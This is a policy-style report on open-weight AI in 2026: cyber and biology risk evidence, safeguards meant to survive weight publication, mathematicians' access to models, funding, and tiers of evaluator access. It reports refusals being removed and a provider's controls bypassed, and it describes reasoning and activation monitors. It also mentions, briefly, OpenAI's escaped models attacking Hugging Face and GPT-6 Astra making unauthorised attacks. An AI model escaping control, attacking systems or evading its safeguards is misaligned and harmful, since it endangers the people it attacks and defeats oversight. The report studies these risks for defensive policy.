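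In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models on its own cyber index. The lag hasn't necessarily grown again since AISI's tests, because the indexes differ and closed models had made an unusually large jump in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI had warned that it couldn't tell from its figure whether open models would repeat that jump.

GLM-5.3 seems to have come close to Mythos Preview on one test. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Anthropic found the model built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

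Other tests show a larger gap between open and closed models. Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open model. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest American closed models.

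### A thousand dollars per Firefox release

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, examined what this level of skill means for ordinary users. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before Firefox users receive the update, and the code gives attackers a clue to the flaw. GLM-5.3 used this delay to compromise all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computation. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest attack took 12 hours.

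The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, or at least $17,000 per version, so a first-time attacker's costs would probably fall between those figures. The team also spent about $100,000 trying similar attacks on Google Chrome, and none succeeded. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because a better open model or better instructions might have worked. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which they thought might be stronger at this kind of work, has since become available to download.

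No provider's safeguards stopped them, including Zhipu's. They had described the task as a security exercise, but a real attacker could say the same. Because these providers could have blocked the work, the study is better evidence of what an open model can do than of how much control is lost when its weights are published. A provider can read the study and start blocking such work, but nobody can block it on a private copy.

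By 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that Lambert took this as a reason not to ban open models. This is fairly weak evidence, because investigators may never find out which model was used in an attack. Closed developers can detect attacks by watching their customers' accounts, but an attack run on a private copy leaves no account records for a developer to check.

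"Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, came later that month. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats it as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also thought reports of overworked emergency responders suggested that the system was working, since more people were now fixing things. Disclosures aren't attacks, and closed models can find such flaws too, so Black October is weak evidence about open weights in particular.

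### The evidence on biology

A model can do the whole job of hacking because it happens on computers. Making a biological weapon also requires laboratory work, so the main question is how much a model helps the person doing that work.

Wallace and colleagues studied a worst case in which an attacker has skilled staff and millions of dollars for computation, but not enough to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They removed gpt-oss's refusals, gave it a browser, and trained it on biology questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. They then compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that didn't refuse.

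The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's updated R1 with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

OpenAI rates a model's biological ability as "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It had rated o3 below that level. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded the modified gpt-oss didn't reach it either, and OpenAI published the weights.

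AI models that do well on written tests may not help people much in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

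Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models did better at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference could be chance (p = 0.059). They also tended to get further through each task before failing. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

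The trial can't rule out a substantial effect, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also caution against treating the result as a worst case. The participants were novices with four hours' training in using the models, and some hardly used them.

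Because the filters were off, the trial is a reasonable guide to what people could do with an open model of the same ability. But by April 2026 an open model, Kimi K2.6, had slightly overtaken GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial, on Epoch AI's general index. Nobody has shown that today's open models give novices as little help as those of 2025 did. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. If those companies had published the weights, they would have lost most of those safeguards.

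### Safeguards designed to survive publication

Developers can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training text and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. To test whether the halving worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount of that data. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

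They concluded that this kind of filtering brought no "easy wins". But if removing the data made so little difference, putting it back may not help attackers much. Halving some of the data is also a mild form of filtering, since a model can learn a fact from the half that remains. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues are more optimistic in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which presents filtering training data as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Even after thorough filtering, a model with a browser can look up what it never learned. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, which relies on the same programming skills that make a model useful.

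Another approach is to make the weights resist fine-tuning. During training, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights to make it less effective. Attackers can keep trying new methods for years after publication, when the developer can no longer change the defence. In 2025 Wallace and colleagues wrote that future releases would probably need such techniques. A year later AISI found that people with the weights can still often reverse refusal training easily. It also found that no current approach guarantees safety, although it expects a combination of several to reduce the risk.

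Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, and let selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues got past those controls with simple techniques a month later.

Testing the worst-case modified version of a model, as OpenAI did, helps the developer decide whether to publish the weights. This is especially useful because nobody can reverse that decision. The test doesn't make the weights any safer, but it is far more realistic than counting how often the unmodified model refuses.

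Its weakness is that the result goes out of date. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and a later attacker may have better ones. In 2025, neither o3 nor any of their versions of gpt-oss completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Less than a year later, GLM-5.2 got about a third of the way through a 32-step attack. The networks were different, but nobody could have learned much about the models of 2026 from a safety margin measured in 2025.

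### How much does one more release add?

Supporters of a release often argue that people can already get similar help elsewhere, so the release should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what already exists. OpenAI relied partly on this argument for gpt-oss. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues hadn't given the other open models the same worst-case training, so their comparison, if anything, overstated how much gpt-oss added.

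The argument is sound for a single release but can fail over a series of them. If each new model is 3 points better than the best existing open one, each release adds little, but ten releases add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also setting limits on absolute risk.

Closed models have been ahead of open ones at hacking for as long as AISI has measured the gap. An open release therefore adds no hacking ability beyond what the best closed model already has, but it lets people use that ability unobserved. How much that matters depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work. If criminals could easily use closed models, they would gain little from an open one that is months behind.

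Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, supports publishing weights but thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams would monitor and block them. If he is right, a new model should be compared with the best open model already available. By that standard, GLM-5.3 added a good deal. Zhipu reported that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while CAISI had measured Kimi K3, released a month earlier, at 32%. The two testers may have used different settings, but the difference is large. The marginal-risk argument was therefore much stronger for gpt-oss in 2025 than for GLM-5.3 a year later. It will be strong again for the next open model that only matches GLM-5.3.

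### What defenders can do with the same models

A model can find the same flaws for the people who maintain software as it can for an attacker. Saxe argues that wide access favours the defenders because there are more of them, they have more GPUs, and they can check their software before releasing it. He thinks skilled attackers have less to gain because they could already get into almost any organisation. He also points out that AI tools for deceiving people have been available for several years without transforming crime.

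Defenders have made good use of an open model at least once. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's escaped models attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one such attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

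Defenders may also get the better models first. Fasano and colleagues say that partners with early access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. Mozilla, which also had early access, fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

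Yet GLM-5.3 compromised six Firefox versions that autumn. The earlier repairs still helped, because each bug fixed in April left one fewer for GLM-5.3 to find. But a head start of several months couldn't remove the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, which recurs with every new fix. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but that may still be too slow when an attack takes 12 hours to build.

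For flaws that defenders find themselves, the measured lag gives a rough deadline. Defenders have four to seven months after a closed model's release, plus any early access they had, to find the flaws, write the fixes and get them installed before an open model has similar skills. A browser maker can install a fix on most of its users' computers within days, which leaves nearly all of that time for finding flaws and writing fixes. If a hospital needs a year to update its equipment, the open model will arrive at least five months before the fix does.

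## Why keep open-weight reasoning models, and who will pay for them?

Published weights help attackers as well as defenders, so the case for publishing them depends on how much good they do. Supporters point to reproducible science, the privacy of unpublished work, continued access, lower prices, safety research, and the need for a check on a few powerful companies. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others, and some support a different remedy. Mathematics in autumn 2026 is a useful case because many of the field's biggest new results came from a model that hardly any mathematicians could use.

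### Results from a model nobody else could run

OpenAI began training the model on 28 August. By 21 September the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

Earlier that month, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had signed a statement criticising how AI companies announce such results. Сизов (2026), in *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється*, writes that they object to companies publishing in a hurry, without explaining the new ideas properly or citing the work behind them. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, reports that nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement by 22 September.

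OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board. The mathematicians instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which the Institute for Advanced Study hosts. Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, work unpaid and can only advise. Martin Hairer, another member, expected the companies to use the group's advice for publicity. But he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about bad practice if they refused to explain what good practice is.

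AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies, and published its advice on 29 September. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens with a request that companies stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. If companies continue, AGMAI wants them to publish, for each result, the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the chain of thought, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also wants them to report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and to help pay for the work of understanding the proofs. AGMAI reports that a "clear plurality" of respondents, which could be less than half, supported these recommendations.

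The advice ends with a section on access. Capucci (2026) summarizes it as saying that the companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, adds that the aim is to avoid a hierarchy in world science.

OpenAI published hundreds of results a week later. It followed some of the advice, for example by disclosing roughly how many problems it had tried, but it did not release the model. The Association for Human Mathematics replied the next day in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), calling the release "a demonstration of power" and urging mathematicians to stop working with the company.

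Other mathematicians were less hostile. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that nobody should preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working. He wants more public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI systems make the discoveries.

### Can outsiders repeat the work?

Scientists normally expect to repeat each other's experiments, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the October runs. Mathematicians had already warned in June, in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, that AI was making it harder to maintain traditional standards of transparency and independent verification.

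But this probably matters least in mathematics, where a reader can check a proof without the tool that found it. Open weights add almost nothing for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. *陶哲轩x邓煜重磅采访* (王, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers over sign errors, which a reader can find using only the paper.

Open weights matter more for claims about the model. When a developer announces that its model proved a theorem, readers learn only that the chance of success isn't zero. It could be one in two or one in 10,000. Someone with the weights could run the same prompt 200 times. Ten successes would put the rate at about 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 9%, and another group could repeat the test years later. Without the weights, readers have to trust the developer's account. The team behind First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics,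 decided this wasn't good enough. Its second round requires access and transparency from any participating company, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

Even with a model's weights, researchers can't easily trace its ideas to their sources. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, told the interviewer in 王's article that citations record how ideas pass from one person to the next, and that AI models blend centuries of work with few or no citations. To trace an idea, a researcher would need to search the training data. Few developers publish that data, so this part of the argument supports only models that are open-source in the strict sense, with public training data.

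### Who sees the draft?

A mathematician who asks a model for help with an unfinished proof shows the idea to whoever runs the model. In 2026 that could be a company working on the same problem. Сизов reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University asked whether OpenAI had used his work in Codex, its coding tool, to produce its Navier–Stokes proof. His question does not establish that OpenAI did so, but Koukoulopoulos (2026) argues in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* that even the possibility of such reuse can seriously damage researchers' trust.

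In *AI and Mathematical Research*, the German mathematicians Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) call for a ban on using privileged access to somebody's unpublished ideas to get a result first. They compare the practice to front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of a client's order. They also want information barriers inside the companies and independent audits of where the data goes. They think protection should be the default, because researchers often can't tell in advance which of their ideas will matter.

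None of this strictly requires open weights. Closed developers already sell services that promise not to keep customers' data, and Mozilla counts this sort of packaged compliance among closed models' advantages over open ones. Someone who uses an open model through a host also shows the host every prompt, and a private copy of a leading model is too expensive for one person.

Still, an ordinary hosting company doesn't employ mathematicians who compete with its customers to prove theorems, and a customer who distrusts one host can use the same model on another. An open model also prevents some disputes, because nobody has to wonder whether OpenAI read a draft that was never sent to it. A contract can't give the same assurance, because the customer usually can't check whether the company keeps to it.

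Privacy protects work only until publication. Julia Stadlmann spent two years improving a record about gaps between prime numbers that had stood for more than a decade, and AI-assisted efforts beat her result within days, according to Koukoulopoulos.

### Keeping an old version

A developer can change or withdraw a closed model at any time. OpenAI and Anthropic have both limited access when demand was high. A company can also suddenly end its support for a field. Sizov reports that OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after researchers there criticised the company.

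Open weights only partly protect against this. Models improve so fast that few people want last year's, and hosts will stop serving a model once demand for it disappears. A laboratory that still wants the old version then has to rent the GPUs itself.

But keeping the ability to run an old model costs very little, because Kimi K3's files fit on one ordinary hard drive and a research group can rent GPUs for a weekend when it needs them. A team that has spent two years building a formal library around one model can rerun its old tests after an upgrade and see what broke. Anyone studying how a model behaves also benefits, since nobody can check a result about a version that no longer exists. Being able to keep using the same model is therefore a good argument for published weights in research, but a weaker one for ordinary users who want the best current model.

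### Is price the real obstacle?

In September, Mozilla put the best open model's price at 60% of the leading closed model's. That is a useful saving, but a better model may need fewer attempts, which would reduce it.

Availability, rather than price, also kept mathematicians from OpenAI's best results. In *Mathematicians need to act*, the blogger tasmin was most struck by the cost of one of the August advances, about $2,000. Many departments could afford that, but they couldn't have bought the result in August because the model that produced it wasn't for sale.

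Small sums matter to people with little money. Alice Barbora Tumpach, a mathematician affiliated with Lille University, lives on a competitive scholarship and has no professional AI account. In Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026), she proposes that every paper list the resources its author had. At Kimi's price, $20 buys two million tokens, or about 11 hours of continuous reasoning, not counting charges for reprocessing earlier text. A subsidised account with a closed developer would help her just as much while the subsidy lasted.

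The stronger price argument is that open models create competition. Any host can sell access to an open model, so no host can charge much more than the computation costs. Developers of closed models have to take that price into account when they set their own prices for tasks the open model can also do.

### Looking inside the model

Outsiders can learn a lot about a closed model by watching what it does, which is how the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised attacks by GPT-6 Astra. But finding out why a model does something usually requires more access.

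Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing a number halfway through a finished chain of thought and having the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, and the model didn't notice and correct the change, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. Developers who monitor agents by reading their reasoning need to know how often this happens, but a customer who sees only a summary of the reasoning can't run the experiment.

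Another kind uses the numbers the network computes. Researchers record them while the model works, look for a pattern that appears when it is about to break a rule, and suppress that pattern to see whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI uses detectors to monitor internal activity in its own models. Outside researchers can develop and test such detectors only on models whose weights they have. Fully open projects such as K2-Horizon also release intermediate versions, so researchers can see when in training a behaviour appeared.

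Open models let researchers rule out bad methods cheaply, even though closed models most need study. A detector that misses planted misbehaviour in an open model is unlikely to be reliable in a stronger closed one. A method that works on Kimi may still fail on a model that runs for days and controls what it writes in its chain of thought. This is a serious limit, but it applies more to measurements than to methods. Closed developers could also give selected researchers access, but they would then decide who studies their models and might be less likely to choose their critics.

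### A check on a few companies

Koukoulopoulos fears a two-tier system in which scientists employed or selected by AI companies have tools that nobody else can buy. Hofer (2026), in *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?*, worries about who sets the direction. He recalls that Japan joined the Genesis Mission, an AI programme of the US Department of Energy, on condition that AI for mathematics be a priority. He suspects that if officials believe AI will do all the mathematics, they may invite mathematicians only after making the important decisions.

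Open weights limit how far everybody else can fall behind, although they don't take the best model away from OpenAI or redistribute its GPUs. A company can still exclude its critics from the newest abilities, which could end careers if open models were three years behind. If they are four to six months behind, the exclusion lasts only that long.

Users of open models also depend on a few companies, but only for future models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens in August 2026 had open weights, according to Mozilla. Chinese companies built seven of those eight. If a Chinese developer stopped publishing, it couldn't take back the models people already have, whereas a closed developer can cut a customer off the same day.

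This argument is in tension with the one about misuse. Because nobody can take an open-weight model away from its users, critics can keep using it even if a company would exclude them, but so can criminals whose accounts a company would ban. The case for this protection therefore depends on what the model can do. It is stronger for a model that helps with proofs than for one that is nearly as good at hacking as the best closed models.

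### What can mathematicians do with a model some months behind?

Several groups are building on open models anyway. Tao chairs the board of the SAIR Foundation, which supports AI for science. Its *Building Open Models for the Mathematical Community* invites mathematicians to decide together how such models are trained and tested. The foundation promises open weights and code, documented training data, and no training on a user's work without explicit consent.

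Its modest first aims are for the models to help people follow difficult arguments, check references, explore examples, write code and formalise proofs. A lag of some months matters little for most of this. Deng Yu, a Fields medallist at the University of Chicago, describes a similar use in 王's article, where a mathematician who already knows the route to a proof leaves the long calculations in the middle to a machine. The person still does the hard part, which is choosing the route.

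Open models could also help people understand the October results. Deng distinguishes problems that somebody has proved from problems that people understand, two groups that used to be almost the same. Explaining a published proof is usually easier than finding it, so a model that could never have produced one of OpenAI's proofs may still help a student read it. The model may also miss an error, as the Nemotron judges did, so translating the proof into Lean is safer than asking a model whether it looks right.

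The tools around the model may matter as much as the model. According to UCLA's *Mathematicians develop their own AI tools amid concerns over commercial models*, Tao founded a nonprofit and has demonstrated its platform, Open Math OS, which combines open models, cloud computing and ways to work together. Caltech (2026) has built another platform with the American Institute of Mathematics to organise mathematical work.

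Thirty-two mathematicians considered openness more broadly at a two-day meeting at Harvard in October, where one of the five working groups dealt with open-source tools. The ten main recommendations in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) include shared repositories, reusable formal libraries and partnerships with industry, but none is specifically about open-weight models. Libraries and repositories work with any model, so they stay useful when the model changes.

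A model some months behind is no use for beating OpenAI to a famous problem. SAIR doesn't propose to try.

### Would equal access to a closed model be enough?

If OpenAI gave every mathematician access to its internal model, most of them would probably be better off with it than with Kimi. That access would also remove much of the reason for AGMAI's opening request. Equal access would still leave other needs unmet.

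| Need | Equal access to a closed model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest abilities | Yes, if access includes internal models | Some months behind |
| Repeating an experiment years later | Only if the developer keeps that version running | Yes |
| Keeping drafts from a competitor | Depends on a contract and audits | Yes, on a private copy or an independent host |
| A low price | Depends on a subsidy | Hosts compete, but users pay for computation |
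| Studying the model's internals | Only with special permission | Yes |
| Tracing the source of an idea | Depends on the developer | Only if the developer also publishes the data |

The two remedies work well together. A mathematician could use an open model for private drafts and a closed one for harder problems. Alfes and colleagues add the condition that nobody should suffer professionally for choosing not to use a particular AI system, especially a commercial one, and neither remedy meets this condition by itself.

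### Why Chinese companies give their models away

All these plans assume that someone will keep paying to train new models and will publish them. Chinese companies have done most of this so far. A hedge fund backs DeepSeek, shareholders fund Zhipu and MiniMax, and Moonshot makes money by selling access to Kimi.

Publishing a model's weights makes commercial sense for a company that is behind. Few customers would choose an unknown model that is slightly worse than Claude, but many will try one they can download, and hosts will advertise it for free. American customers who wouldn't send their data to China can use a Chinese model through an American host. Because chips are scarce, a developer may also lack the GPUs to serve the whole world, so it loses less by letting other companies host its model.

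These reasons get weaker as a company succeeds. A developer with the best model and enough GPUs would lose real revenue by giving the model away, and shareholders may ask why.

### American open weights return

In mid-October 2026, Meta published Muse Spark Open, which was then the strongest American open model. It has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, places it between Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. He estimates that Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the startup Reflection, roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Without those two, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one.

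Meta hasn't openly released its best models. Days before releasing Muse Spark Open, it announced two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept them closed. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, released after version 1.3 was out.

The licence requires products to display "Built with Muse" and users to accept a policy on permitted uses. Companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement. The terms also cover the model's outputs and any models derived from it, so it is unclear whether others can safely use it to generate training data. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. That would be difficult for SAIR, because it wants to publish its own models under standard open licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0.

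Nvidia and Amazon have a simpler motive. Nvidia sells GPUs, so it profits when more people run large models, whoever built them. It can treat the money it spends on its Nemotron models partly as a cost of selling hardware. Amazon rents out computers, and anyone who runs its model Ergo on them becomes a customer. Both have less reason than Moonshot to worry about someone else hosting their models, although either could still decide that a closed model would earn more.

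There is demand for American models. Lambert finds that Western open models get far more use than Chinese ones of the same size and quality, even though the Chinese models are usually released first.

### Why free weights are hard to fund

A company that hosts somebody else's model pays for GPUs but not for training, so it can sell tokens at little more than the cost of generating them. The developer has to match that price or lose customers, and either way it earns little to fund training its next model.

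Suppose a developer spends $200 million on a model, close to Zhipu's annual bill for research compute, and earns $1 per million tokens after paying for the GPUs. It has to sell 200 trillion tokens to recover its money. If other hosts handle three-quarters of the use, total use must reach 800 trillion tokens for the developer to break even. If those hosts pay the developer 20 cents per million tokens, the figure falls to 500 trillion. This is why Moonshot and Meta ask large companies for separate agreements. But competition could easily push the margin well below $1, and a share of it would then cover little of the model's cost.

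A developer can also be the only seller of a model for a while before publishing its weights. Moonshot did this for twelve days with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which isn't long if a model stays competitive for three months. Waiting longer would bring in more money, but each extra day would add a day to the lag between open-weight and closed models.

Meanwhile, training costs are rising. The final run for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model cost about three times as much as DeepSeek-V3's. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at MiniMax and Zhipu, the whole effort behind V4-Pro would have cost between $50 million and $440 million. Even the low end is more than a university or an ordinary charity could pay every year.

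### Public money and charity

The charitable sums announced so far are much smaller. The Simons Foundation (2026) has launched a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. OpenAI has pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation, according to Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026). Neither sum would pay for a leading model, and the Simons money is for a different purpose.

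Donations can fund much more work when someone else has already paid for the base model. The reinforcement learning behind R1 cost only about $300,000 in GPU time. A foundation could afford several projects of that size, even if some experiments failed, to train an existing open model on formal proofs or on explaining papers. SAIR also plans to get compute from industry partners, on terms that protect its independence.

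That would leave SAIR with a difficult choice of base model. It has promised documented training data and work that independent teams can reproduce. It can't fully keep that promise if it starts from Kimi or GLM, because their developers don't publish the training data. It could start from a fully open model such as Olmo or a K2-Horizon model, but the result would probably be less capable.

Koukoulopoulos proposes a far larger project, a "CERN for AI-assisted science", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. Researchers would get free basic access to a publicly funded frontier system and would apply for more computing power when a project needed it. He points out that Canada has committed C$2 billion over five years to AI computing, and that the EU is offering up to €10 billion for as many as seven very large computing centres and expects this to attract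 at least €20 billion more.

If the money came in as planned and the EU built all seven centres, each would have over €4 billion. That is roughly a hundred times the cost of a final run like V4-Pro's, so a European open model wouldn't fail for lack of machines. It would still need experienced engineers, data, training environments, and permission to use a large block of GPUs for months when companies and other scientists also wanted them. This has worked on a smaller scale in Switzerland, where, Mozilla reports, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, code and data.

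Public funding doesn't guarantee open weights, however. The system Koukoulopoulos describes could be a service that scientists log in to, with the weights kept private for safety. It would give them access, privacy from commercial rivals and some independence from companies, but researchers could examine the weights or keep an old version only if the public body published them.

### If the main suppliers stopped publishing

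The models already published would keep working, but their capabilities would stay roughly the same while closed models improved. At the pace Epoch AI has measured, a year without new open models would widen the gap on its index from about 8 points to about 22.

Other people could improve the old models somewhat, as Zhipu did when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. But few of them have Zhipu's training environments and GPUs, and some have relied on Chinese models as teachers.

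If Chinese companies alone stopped releasing open models, the loss would at first be small, because Amazon's Ergo is less than three months behind Kimi. It would be more serious if American companies, no longer under pressure from Chinese models, also kept their best models to themselves, as Meta already does. Companies are more likely to pull back gradually than to stop suddenly. They might wait longer before publishing, tighten their licences, or release only their small models for free. DeepSeek's price rise in August may be an early sign that these companies need to earn more.

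Different users would notice at different times. A mathematician who formalises proofs with an open model could continue for years. Safety researchers would soon be studying models that no longer resembled those in use. A scientist whom a closed developer had refused as a customer would fall further behind every month.

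## What forms of access exist short of public weights, and what do the laws say?

Developers can give outsiders more than chat access to a model without releasing its weights. Security firms, academics and testers already use versions of closed models that the public can't get. The terms differ in what the developer can see and how quickly it can end someone's access. Most AI laws impose duties when a model is released, though a few now also cover models that a company uses only internally.

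### Internal use and chosen partners

The most restrictive arrangement is internal use, where only the developer's staff can run the model. The developer can read every session and stop the model at once, as OpenAI did with its unit-distance model. But everyone who checks the model works for the company that owns it, so outsiders learn about its failures only if the company reports them or the model attacks computers outside the company.

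A developer can also let a partner use an unreleased model, as Anthropic did with Physical Superintelligence. The partner can then publish its findings. But these are private deals, and a university researcher has no obvious way to ask for the same terms.

### Vetted users

A developer can check who people are and what they work on before giving them access to a model's dangerous skills. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI did it for GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. The developer still sees every request and can close an account. Bans are also more effective than they are on a public service, because a banned user can't simply sign up again under another name.

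Vetting becomes less reliable as a programme grows. Suppose one approved user in 1,000 is dishonest or loses a password to someone who is. The chance that a programme includes at least one such account is then about 10% with 100 users and 99% with 5,000. A large programme therefore needs monitoring as well as vetting, but keeping the programme small leaves out most of the people who have software to defend.

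Limited access also requires someone to choose the users. The US government now has a role in choosing who can use the models best at hacking, but when the White House previewed its plans in August, it was unclear who would count as a "trusted partner" or whether foreign governments could qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

### Research access

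Researchers who study how a model works need more than its answers. With structured access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and researchers use an interface that allows operations such as training a copy on new data, recording the network's internal activity or reading the probability of each token.

Those probabilities can save a great deal of sampling. Suppose a dangerous command is ten tokens long, and the model has a 30% chance of choosing each token in turn. It would write the full command about once in 170,000 tries (0.3¹⁰), so a researcher who only reads answers would probably need well over 100,000 tries to see it once. A researcher who can read the probabilities can calculate that figure in a single pass, but only for wordings they think to test.

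OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered credits for the company's standard API, which lowers the cost of access but doesn't let researchers examine the models' internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded US service based at Northeastern University, lets researchers remotely read and change the internal activity of large models. It can do this because the models it hosts have open weights.

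Closed developers have reasons to be careful about granting access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and that letting people retrain a model teaches them how to get round its safeguards. Researchers object that the developer can watch each experiment before publication and can cut off anyone whose results it dislikes.

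### Outside evaluators

Evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities, often before its release. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for them.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model and read its answers, sometimes with the chain of thought or with refusals removed | Topics left out of the training data, the standing instructions, a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
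| AL2 | Also read token probabilities and some internal activity, and train the model on chosen data | Test methods and sample sizes, and how well the filters perform | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Also read and change all internal activity, train towards any objective, and test the filters separately | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

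The length of access matters as much as its depth. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. If each test of a long-running model takes three days, one week allows two consecutive rounds of testing and four weeks allow nine. Evaluators can run hundreds of tests in parallel, but if the first round reveals a faulty set-up, they need another round to correct it. During a long evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version different from the one tested.

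An evaluator with deeper access has more to lose or leak. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, sorts the dangers into seven categories, including theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, stolen passwords, and access that continues after the evaluation should have ended. The report, which covers only closed models, rates each danger for six kinds of access and divides responsibility for the remedies between developers and evaluators. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts, some of them from AI companies.

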